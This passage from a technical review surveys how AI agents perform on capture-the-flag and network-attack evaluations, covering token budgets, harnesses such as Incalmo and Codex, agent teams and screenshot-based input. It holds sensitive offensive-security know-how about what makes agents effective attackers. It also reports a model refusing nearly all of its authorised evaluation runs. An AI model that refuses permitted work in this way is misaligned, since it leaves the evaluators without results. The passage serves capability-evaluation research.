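To determine whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the growth rate at the cap:

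*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the success rate at a given token budget, log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, and *g* is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model has solved 62% of tasks by 25 million tokens and 65% by 50 million, *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points.

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still growing if *g* is at least 1, and all ten models met this threshold on the CTF tasks. With 355 runs per model, only two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to meet it. The result shows that the curves had not gone completely flat, but it doesn't show that every model had much left to gain.

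The differences between generations are clearer. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how steeply each curve rose once a model began to solve tasks. The rank correlation between release date and steepness was 0.94, where 1 would mean that a newer model always had the steeper curve. By contrast, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent trend in the gain per token in its own data, although the largest useful budget grew over time. Newer models may therefore be getting better at using long runs on security tasks in particular.

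### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model's curve can be higher because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, needs fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks that older models solved only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues separate these effects with regressions that use a time scale from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest. For the CTF tasks, the oldest is OpenAI's o3 and the newest is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later. Each coefficient estimates the difference between the two ends of the scale on a task of average difficulty.

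| Component | What it measures | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whether the model solves a task in at least two of five runs | +0.488 | About 49 percentage points more likely |
| Efficiency | Output tokens used to solve a task within reach, as a base-10 logarithm | −0.599 | About a quarter as many tokens |
| Reliability | Share of runs that succeed on a task within reach | +0.218 | About 22 percentage points higher |

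All three effects are statistically significant. The gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks.

The efficiency figures are hard to compare across models because each covers only the tasks that model could solve, and newer models solved harder ones. Using only the 27 tasks within reach of every model, McFadyen and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.396, which means about 40% as many tokens. The figures also count only the tokens that the model writes, so total token use may not have fallen by the same proportion.

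AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

### Where extra budget helps less

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside security. The table shows the average gain with the larger budget over the usual one, or over the top of the usual range where the budget was given as a range.

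| Test | Subject | Increase in tokens per run | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |

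HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger token budget barely improving scores, since its budget grew more than 600-fold. Scores on the two software tests improved just as little, but their usual budgets were already large and the budget increases were small. AISI reports that software performance rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. The agents answering HealthBench had no tools, and another model marked their answers against criteria written by doctors.

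In a small coding experiment, feedback mattered more as the token budget grew. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 80% of them by making several independent attempts and keeping the best one, and 58% by repeatedly revising its answer after feedback. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 93% by revising after feedback and 78% through independent attempts. Reasoning without feedback reached 73%.

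The agents in AISI's CTF tests also got feedback from the harness, which told them whether they had completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such messages only on the non-security tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the agents were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with the messages and 12.7 without them. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where agents could run code, the messages had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

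CTF agents might manage without a checker's confirmation, since a flag usually has a recognisable format. An intruder on a real network has no checker to confirm that a stolen file is the important one, so an agent there might stop too early or keep looking for something it has already found. The CTF curves do not measure either of these mistakes.

On some security tasks, a larger budget helps little even when agents get feedback. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on Cybench and on a defensive exercise in which they search a company's logs to answer questions about past attacks. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per Cybench run increased success from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the defensive exercise, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The harness gave a hint after each wrong answer,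 so a lack of feedback cannot fully explain the small gain. Kassianik and colleagues think that success depended more on choosing the right searches than on making more of them.

### How far the line might continue

To show why token budgets matter for safety decisions, AISI gives a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.64 doublings, so the 25-point gain averages about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

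If the same line continued, getting from 30% to 60% would take about 5.6 more doublings (30 / 5.4), or nearly 48 times as many tokens. Each run would then use about 2.4 billion tokens. If costs rose in proportion, a run that cost $60 at 50 million tokens would cost nearly $2,900.

The line has to bend eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%, but it could bend much earlier. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues show in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the straight line comes from averaging across tasks. On a single task, the chance of success instead stays near zero at small budgets, rises over a fairly narrow range and then levels off.

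Suppose a test has five tasks that need about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget adds one solved task, so the total rises in a straight line. At 32 million tokens the line goes flat because no tasks are left to solve. The hypothetical model would reach 60% only if the test contained enough tasks that it could solve with hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. Tasks that need a fact the model cannot obtain would stay unsolved at any budget. Jorgensen and colleagues also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to solve.

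Some evidence suggests that the trend continues beyond 50 million tokens. AISI says the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million. It also cites a software test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

Most of the evidence against comes from outside security. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, usually draws agents' scores levelling off at lower spending than people's. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems that have no perfect answer, such as fitting shapes into a small space. They compared each agent's progress with the best result it would get from many fresh starts.

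They compare results using the Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better result. Making ten times as many attempts from scratch always adds exactly 400 points. For example, if one group has 10 attempts and another has 100, all equally likely to be the best of the 110, the larger group contains the best attempt with probability 100/110, or ten-to-one odds.

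At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were building on what they had learned. At the largest budgets, the combined results showed all four gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. After the first few context compactions, they did no better than fresh starts and often did worse. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to having the better result about 82% of the time. Ten short sessions did worse than either.

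Long runs compared more favorably with repeated attempts in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. Splitting the full budget into ten separate runs added 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on FrontierMath, but lowered the scores of some of the newest models. They did not make this comparison for security tasks. The narrow range that Jorgensen and colleagues found suggests that ten short runs will usually fail on a challenge that needs one long run, but it may still be worth abandoning a long run that goes wrong early.

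### What a success costs

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this dip on their difficult challenges.

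In AISI's hypothetical model, a larger token budget can raise both the success rate and the number of tokens used per success. If failed runs use their whole budget, 100 runs with 2 million tokens each use about 200 million tokens and succeed five times, or about 40 million tokens per success. With 50 million tokens each, 30 of the 100 runs succeed, and the total is between 117 and 167 million tokens per success, depending on how early the successful runs finish.

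Twenty-five short runs use no more tokens than one long run, but whether they are the better choice depends on how their 5% success rate is spread across tasks. If every short run has an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 runs will solve it at least once 72% of the time. If the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, 25 runs still solve only 5% of tasks.

Kassianik and colleagues report actual costs on 39 Cybench tasks, with three runs per task. Their published cost per solved task appears to divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of tasks solved in a single run. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's total is $94.58, but one run of each task could cost at most $81.90 under the $2.10 limit per run. The last column below instead gives the total divided by the number of successful runs across all three.

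| Model | Limit per run | Success rate | Runs refused (of 117) | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.14 |

Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit brought 12 more successful runs for another $18.45, or about $1.54 each, more than four times its average cost per success under the lower limit. GPT-5.6 Sol looks cheapest only because it refused nearly every task, and refusals cost almost nothing. Cost per success is therefore misleading without the success rate.

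### Human time and tokens

Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI has measured how many more. For 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to succeed. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens = *k* × (human time)^*b*

Here *k* is a constant and *b* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

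AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. That makes token use rise faster with task length than AISI's own formula does. Even with *b* at 1.0, if a one-minute task needs a few thousand tokens, an hour-long task should need 60 times as many, or a few hundred thousand. The fitted range is the better guide, although individual tasks vary widely around it.

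The power law explains why a fixed budget distorts measurements of long tasks in particular. The budget runs out on those tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. AISI estimated that one recent model could complete CTF tasks about 40 minutes long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about four hours long at the same success rate with 50 million.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of what people call inference scaling is larger tasks needing more work, as they do for people. As long as token use grows in proportion to the time a human would need, the agent costs a constant fraction of what the human does. Beyond some task length, returns level off and each improvement needs more and more compute.

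That would appear in the formula as a value of *b* above 1. AISI's fit does not show this, but it includes only tasks that some agent solved. It would therefore leave out CTF tasks that need more than 50 million tokens, which are the most likely to raise *b*.

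## Tools and the software around the model

A larger token budget lets an agent take more actions, but what each action can achieve depends on the tools in its harness. A working command line and the right security software have helped in nearly every test. Elaborate designs, such as teams of agents with separate roles, have helped less, and general-purpose coding agents now perform nearly as well as many of them. The clearest exception is attacks on networks of many machines, where a specialised harness has let agents succeed on almost every network after they had failed on almost all of them without it.

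### What tools add

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and often makes mistakes in long calculations. Many cryptography challenges involve numbers hundreds of digits long, which a short Python program can multiply or divide exactly.

Tools also let the model observe its target. Its training data doesn't show which programs a particular server is running today, so the model has to run a command and read the output. It can also use commands to test ideas. If it suspects that a website accepts forged logins, it can try one, whereas without tools it could only judge whether the idea sounds plausible.

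*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) included three web challenges involving cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The agents recognised the flaw every time but consistently failed to get the flag, because they had no browser in which the code could run.

### Five kinds of tooling

- Plain command line: the agent sends a command, and the harness returns the output once the command has finished. This is enough for reading files, running scripts and sending most network requests.
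- Interactive programs: some programs stay open and wait for more input. A debugger, for example, pauses another program so that the user can inspect its memory. A simple harness may hang while it waits for such a program to finish.
- Preinstalled security software: testers often use Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with programs for security testing.
- Reference knowledge: the harness searches a library or the web and puts relevant passages into the model's context.
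- Teams of agents: one agent might plan, another run commands and another review the work. They can all be the same model with different instructions.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared four harnesses on Cybench, including one with an interactive terminal and one with web search. Extra tools helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o.

### EnIGMA and Palisade's plain agents

InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, shows how much early testers underestimated models by using weak harnesses. GPT-4 solved 40 of its 100 tasks in the original experiment. In 2024, an agent called EnIGMA solved 72. Its developers credited the improvement to the tools they had given it for working with interactive programs.

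Palisade Research, an AI safety group, then tried to do better with ordinary methods. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, its agent solved 81 of 85 tasks without interactive programs or even a text editor. Palisade left out 15 other tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Even if all 15 counted as failures, the agent would have solved 81 of 100. However, Palisade counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

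Palisade's result shows that an agent could score high on this set without interactive tools, but the tools may still have helped EnIGMA. Measuring their contribution would require running EnIGMA with and without them on the same model. Debuggers also had little chance to help, since only one of the 85 tasks was a binary exploitation challenge.

Palisade's own agent was simple. Before each command, the model wrote a short thought about what to do next, a method called ReAct. Partway through the run, a stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote a plan. Palisade also installed security tools and let the agent see its whole history instead of the last five steps.

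These changes mattered far more than the choice of planning model. With the original type of harness, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks within ten attempts. With Palisade's harness, it solved 79 within five attempts, even when it wrote its own plans. The model had the same training data in both cases, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

Palisade then changed one part of its best agent at a time:

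| Change | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No added security software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Structured output forces the model's replies into a fixed format so that the harness can always find a valid command. Without it, the agent solved eight fewer tasks, a larger drop than any other change to the harness caused. Formatting errors may therefore explain many failures in earlier tests that looked like a lack of skill.

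Memorisation could still have inflated all of these scores. When Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, the agent got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which suggested to Palisade that the tasks were easy. But agents sometimes submitted flags from other tasks, so Palisade concluded that the training data probably included part of the set.

### Security software and written advice

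*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten newer models from seven providers on harder challenges, using all 200 in NYU CTF Bench. The experiment had a factorial design, which combines different settings of several factors and can show whether a feature that helps in one set-up hurts in another.

Switching from Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, to Kali Linux with more than 100 security tools raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 more challenges out of 200. By comparison, Palisade's agent lost only 3.5 points without its added software. University-level challenges probably need specialised programs more often than high-school ones do. An agent on Ubuntu could perhaps install the programs it needs, but it would have to work out which one was missing and use turns to install it.

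Extra written guidance was less useful. In the well-equipped Kali environment, scores often fell when the agent received opening instructions generated by an "auto-prompter" or tips for each challenge category, possibly because general advice leads the agent to use the usual method when a challenge requires a different one.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) reports a similar result on XBOW's 104 web challenges. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, solved 70 challenges in each of two passes when it ran GPT-5 with its default instructions. With a detailed security prompt, it solved 64 in the first pass and 58 in the second, though two passes are too few to measure the loss precisely. Another version of the prompt also failed to improve on the default and cost more.

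Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the 200 challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%, a smaller gap than the one between Kali and Ubuntu. These scores depend partly on how well each model works with the harness's tools, so they are not a pure ranking of the models.

### Do teams of agents help?

The 200-challenge experiment used a team in which a planner assigned work to executors. Giving the two roles to models of different strength had no meaningful benefit, and teams that used one model for both roles consistently did better than mixed teams. This weakens the case for pairing a strong planner with a cheap executor to save money.

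Bouchari and colleagues looked more closely at the roles themselves. They chose 30 XBOW challenges with no public solutions and solved each one by hand so that they could see where agents went wrong. They then built three systems:

- Executor: one agent explores the website, makes a plan and carries it out.
- Executor and evaluator: a second agent scores each proposed action and can send it back for revision.
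- Planner, executor and evaluator: another agent first explores the site and writes a plan, which the other two then follow.

Each system ran three times per challenge, with up to 50 steps per run. Bouchari and colleagues compared these systems with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which they ran only once per challenge because of usage limits.

| System | Model | Challenges solved at least once (of 30) | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
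|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 | Not reported | 36.7 | $1.43 | 162 s |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

With GPT-5, extra roles made the agent more consistent and cheaper without increasing the number of challenges it could solve. The number of challenges solved in all three runs rose from 12 with the executor alone to 16 with the full team. The full team cost about a third less but took nearly three times as long.

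Much of the saving came from unsuccessful runs. A lone executor often drifted into plausible but irrelevant searches. In one run, it found a way past a website's filter but didn't use it, and spent its remaining steps looking for the flag in image files. The full team was more likely to stop once its plan had clearly failed.

Claude Code solved 19 challenges in its only run, whereas the 19 credited to each of the GPT-5 systems are the best of three runs. Its success rate per run was therefore 63%, against 59% for the full team. This suggests that someone could get a competitive result without designing any security-specific roles, although the comparison doesn't show which harness was better because the systems used different models.

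Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the shared limit of 19 reflects fundamental weaknesses in how language models reason about security. The planner failed to find the flaw in seven of the 30 challenges, including ones where the fault was in the website's business rules, not its code. But some failures had more practical causes, such as the missing browser and a design that could not perform two actions at once.

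Later results also make a fixed limit unlikely. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 99 of the full 104 challenges over two passes. The 30 challenges come from the same set, so Codex must have solved at least six of the 11 that the full team never solved. However, some of the 104 needed technical repairs before the test.

### What counts as a plain agent

A specialised system's apparent benefit depends on what its developers compare it with. Deng and colleagues, who carried out the 10,620 runs described earlier, compared PentestGPT v2 with a bare agent that could only run commands. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 scored 31 percentage points higher than the bare agent on XBOW.

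*Baselines Before Architecture* uses Codex for the comparison instead:

| Model | Codex, average of single passes | Specialised system | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | MAPTA, 76.9% | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | PentestGPT v2, 85% | 5.2 |

MAPTA is a web-testing system with separate roles for coordinating the work, running commands and confirming that an attack succeeded. PentestGPT v2's advantage shrinks from 31 points to about five when it is compared with Codex. A good coding agent may therefore already provide much of what PentestGPT v2's extra components do.

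However, Codex is itself a carefully developed harness. "Plain" in this comparison means that nobody added security-specific parts. Two other coding agents using the same GPT-5 model solved fewer challenges than Codex in the first pass: OpenCode solved 13 fewer and Pi solved 12 fewer. Both stopped exploring earlier than Codex and cost less than half as much.

MAPTA still cost less, at about $0.21 per challenge against $0.27 for Codex with GPT-5. Two passes with Codex together solved 81 challenges, one more than MAPTA's published total, but the second pass doubled the cost. The experiment used the specialised systems' published scores instead of rerunning the systems, so differences in budgets and in the repaired challenges could account for part of a five-point gap.

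### RAND's retest and the effect of agency

An agent carries out its own ideas, whereas a chatbot only advises a person. Research by RAND, an American policy institute, shows that the practical difference can be large. In an earlier study, people attempted CTF challenges with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. Almost nobody, even among technical users with some security background, solved the harder challenges in the eight hours allowed. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to the results.

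In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stopped responding.

The retest changed both the model and the way people used it, so it cannot show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, RAND would also need to test the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as advisers to people.

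Other tests suggest that both mattered. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved about two-thirds of the XBOW challenges when it ran in Codex, so models of that date could already do a good deal on their own, although RAND's challenges were different. People using a chatbot had to understand its advice, carry it out correctly and report what happened, and they could have made mistakes at any step.

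Newer models also do better when the harness stays the same. Codex's average score on XBOW rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a larger spending limit, but it solved 89 of 104 challenges (86%) within GPT-5's $0.75 limit, so at least 18 points of the gain came without extra spending per challenge. In Bouchari and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the same simple executor more than doubled the number of solved challenges.

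RAND's time and cost figures are less reliable because, at least once, a model found a target that another model had already partly broken into and used that progress to save time. A clean comparison would reset the target before every run. Sperisen and colleagues also treat the episode as a security finding, because an incompletely repaired system could give a later attacker the same head start.

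### Incalmo

The web and CTF tests above mostly involve one target at a time. Incalmo is a harness for attacks on whole networks, and it gives the model much more help than a coding agent does. The model chooses among five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information, or copy data out. Ordinary programs translate each choice into low-level commands.

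Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) designed Incalmo after studying how agents failed on ten simulated networks with just a command line. Between 47% and 90% of the tasks the best earlier harness chose were irrelevant to a successful attack, depending on the model and network. Even when it chose a relevant task, it often wrote the commands wrongly. Its context also filled up with raw output, and in one run a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

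Incalmo has three services that deal with these problems. The first maintains a database of the machines and passwords found so far, so the model can look up what it needs instead of keeping everything in its context. The second works out which machines the agent might be able to reach next. The third maintains a stable connection to machines the agent already controls.

Incalmo is the harness that raised Claude Sonnet 4's result from 3 to 37 of 40 networks in the comparison mentioned earlier. A network counted if any of five trials succeeded. With Incalmo, all five trials succeeded on 28 networks, but the agent captured every important target on only nine. In some trials, the model stopped after the first target even though it could have found more routes through Incalmo's service.

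Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo on ten of the networks, using ten different models:

- With all its parts, Incalmo succeeded on six to nine networks, depending on the model.
- Without the database and route-finding services, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks.
- Without the five high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any network, even though the models could use the other services and choose from 19 predefined lower-level actions.

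The difference between the high-level and lower-level tasks suggests that connecting many small actions was the main obstacle. Another experiment tested whether a model could also do the work of the ordinary programs. On three networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned the attack while other copies of it carried out the tasks. It never succeeded when copies replaced all five programs, but it could succeed on all three networks when a copy replaced only the program for moving between machines.

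The results depend on what Singer and colleagues built into Incalmo, including a library of known flaws and ready-made ways to exploit them. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, notes that some of the tools were made specifically for the test scenarios and that attacks on real networks would require new ones. A success with Incalmo therefore reflects both the model's planning and the knowledge built into the toolkit, and provides little evidence of whether the model could carry out the same attack alone.

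### Working without the toolkit

In January 2026, Anthropic reported on how much of this help newer models still needed. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the Equifax breach, with the standard tools in Kali Linux. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied data from all 48 databases.

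Sonnet 4.5 achieved its two successes in five trials, mentioned earlier, without Incalmo. According to a passage quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026), it immediately recognised a publicly documented flaw and wrote the code to exploit it without looking anything up. In effect, the model had learned some of the knowledge that Incalmo used to provide.

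This flaw was eight years old and unusually well known because of the breach, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same with a flaw published after its training. Sonnet 4.5 still needed the toolkit on five of Anthropic's nine networks, and none of the nine had active defenders.

### Do harness gains fade as models improve?

Sonnet 4.5's progress supports a popular claim that specialised harnesses matter less with each new model. If the model can plan, remember its findings and write correct commands, a harness has less to add. The XBOW results also seem to support this, since the gap between Codex and a specialised system fell from 9.6 points with GPT-5 to 5.2 with GPT-5.2.

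The XBOW evidence is weak, however. The two gaps involve different specialised systems, so they don't show one system's advantage shrinking over time. There is also less room for percentage-point gains as scores approach 100%. Codex with GPT-5 failed 32.7% of the challenges, and MAPTA failed 29% fewer. Codex with GPT-5.2 failed 20.2%, and PentestGPT v2 failed 26% fewer. By this measure, the specialised systems helped almost as much with the newer model.

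The vulnerability-finding test described in the previous section also provides direct evidence that harnesses still matter with recent models. With the same model, two harnesses that discarded old history succeeded half as often as the best one. Even a stronger model could not have used the history they discarded.

The parts of a harness that reason for the model are the most likely to become unnecessary. Category tips already made results worse in some tests, and the extra roles built by Bouchari and colleagues did not help GPT-5 solve more challenges. But a better model still needs the parts that give it access to something, such as a browser to run a page's code, or a way to run several commands at once if the challenge depends on timing. Coding agents can sometimes write or install a missing tool themselves, but only if the environment permits it.

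Incalmo falls between the two because it provides planning aids, working connections and ready-made attack code. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 could do enough of this work itself to succeed some of the time. To measure how quickly the need for the toolkit is disappearing, testers would have to run each new model with and without it on the same networks, and include flaws too recent for the model to have learned.

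## Screenshots, images and documents as input

The agents described so far worked almost entirely by typing commands and reading text output. Many current models also accept images, so a harness can show them a screen. There is little evidence on whether this makes agents better at security work. The main experiment gave every agent some form of image, so it has no text-only baseline, and the agents succeeded too rarely to show whether one kind of input was better than another.

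### How a model reads an image and operates a screen

A model that accepts images usually divides each one into small squares. It converts each square into a list of numbers, the same form it uses for text tokens, and processes the squares and words together. With squares 16 pixels wide, a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 80 × 45 = 3,600 squares. Many models then merge neighbouring squares, and merging them in groups of four would leave 900 tokens. Thirty such screenshots would take up 27,000 tokens of the context window.

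A model can miss small details in a screenshot, especially if the harness shrinks the image first. For example, it may confuse a zero with a capital O and submit the wrong flag.

A computer-use agent, which operates a screen, follows the same loop as a command-line agent. The harness sends a screenshot, and the model replies with an action such as a click at (300, 540), 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The harness clicks there and takes another screenshot. A model can understand a page and still fail because its coordinates land on the neighbouring button.

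### Four kinds of input

| Input | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the whole screen | The model has to locate each control itself and may misread small text |
| Accessibility tree | A text list of the items on the screen, made for assistive software such as screen readers | It omits items that the software's developers did not label, and most of what a picture shows |
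| Screenshot with numbered regions (Set-of-Marks) | A screenshot on which software has outlined and numbered possible targets | The numbers can clutter the picture, or the software may not mark the right target |
| Document | Extracted text, or one image per page | Extracted text loses diagrams and layout, and the model may misread page images |

On a login page, an accessibility tree might list a button named "Log in". In a screenshot with numbered regions, the same button might be labeled 7. The model can then choose 7, and the harness looks up the button's position, so the model does not have to estimate coordinates.

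Giving an agent more types of input does not always improve its results. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compares the accessibility tree, a screenshot, and both together as input for agents that judge work done in office software. Screenshots alone worked best for Word tasks, and the combination worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as the combination.

### Where vision could matter in security work

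- Graphical tools: people operate some security programs mainly through windows and menus. One is Burp Suite, which records and changes the traffic between a browser and a website.
- Image-based forensics: a photograph may show a street sign or a handwritten note that the solver needs.
- Visual web pages: a map, a chart or a puzzle meant to block automated visitors may contain information that is missing from the page's text.
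- Scanned documents: a scan is a picture of a page, so a program cannot extract its text without character-recognition software.

Text-based tools can replace vision in some of these cases. The NYU forensics challenge that hides a QR code can be solved with a short program that draws the code and another that decodes it. The agents that failed at cross-site scripting needed a browser to run the page's code, but a browser controlled by a script might have been enough. An agent may therefore need to use a graphical program without seeing it.

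*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CTFAgent, a text-only agent that solved 19 of 46 challenges in the 2024 picoCTF competition and finished in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams. Compared with human teams on the same score, it did better in cryptography and reverse engineering but worse in the web and miscellaneous categories. Ji and colleagues attribute the weaker results to tools such as Burp Suite that CTFAgent could not operate. They add that it could not solve challenges that depend on information in pictures.

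A text-only agent cannot inspect a photograph, but Ji and colleagues did not test whether vision would have improved CTFAgent's score. CTFAgent solved seven of the eight miscellaneous challenges, so vision could have added at most one there. It solved only three of the seven web challenges, leaving more room for improvement, but vision may not have been needed there because scripts can do much of what people use Burp Suite for.

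Test designers sometimes exclude visual material. When Ji and colleagues used published solutions to write questions about CTF knowledge, they left out solutions with images because a model's mistakes in reading the images could have distorted the results. Scores on such tests don't measure performance on visual tasks.

### HackWorld

In October 2025, *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues) tested computer-use agents on 36 web challenges, of which 26 came from NYU CTF Bench, eight from Cybench and two from InterCode-CTF. The agents operated a Kali Linux desktop with more than 20 security tools and could take at most 30 steps per challenge. Because models can misread text in images, the scoring program accepted flags up to five characters off.

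Six models attempted each of the 36 challenges once with each of three kinds of input, for a total of 648 attempts. The table shows the number of challenges solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Screenshot with numbered regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 1 |
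| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 216 attempts) | 7 (3.2%) | 7 (3.2%) | 6 (2.8%) |

The best score was four of 36, or 11.11%. In a separate test of longer runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four challenges with 15 or 50 steps and six with 100.

Ren and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three kinds of input. They conclude that poor reasoning, planning and tool use hold agents back more than perception does. In the failed runs, agents often found useful clues, such as a file listing parts of a website, but did not follow them up. When a tool returned an error, agents tended to switch to another tool without working out what had gone wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used security tools in about nine out of ten runs but rarely found the flag.

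### What the HackWorld results can show

Each challenge is worth 2.78 percentage points, so most differences between the inputs amount to a single challenge. Similar totals can also hide differences in which challenges were solved. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, it failed two challenges it had solved with the screenshot alone and solved one new one. With only one attempt per setting, either the tree or chance could explain these changes.

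The success rates are too low to rule out even a large effect of input type. If one kind of input had produced seven successes in 216 attempts, another would have needed about 17 for the difference to be significant on a standard test. Ren and colleagues would have needed roughly 700 attempts with each kind of input to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 3.2% to 6.5%.

Even these estimates are generous, because they treat all attempts as independent and equally informative. Three of the six models solved no challenges with any input, so half the attempts could not reveal a difference. The successes were also concentrated on a few challenges. Two challenges account for nine of the 12 successes in the detailed results for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with the first two inputs and Claude 4 Opus with screenshots.

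The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that all three inputs include a screenshot. The experiment therefore tests whether extra labels help an agent that can already see the screen. To measure what vision contributes, it would also need agents that receive only text.

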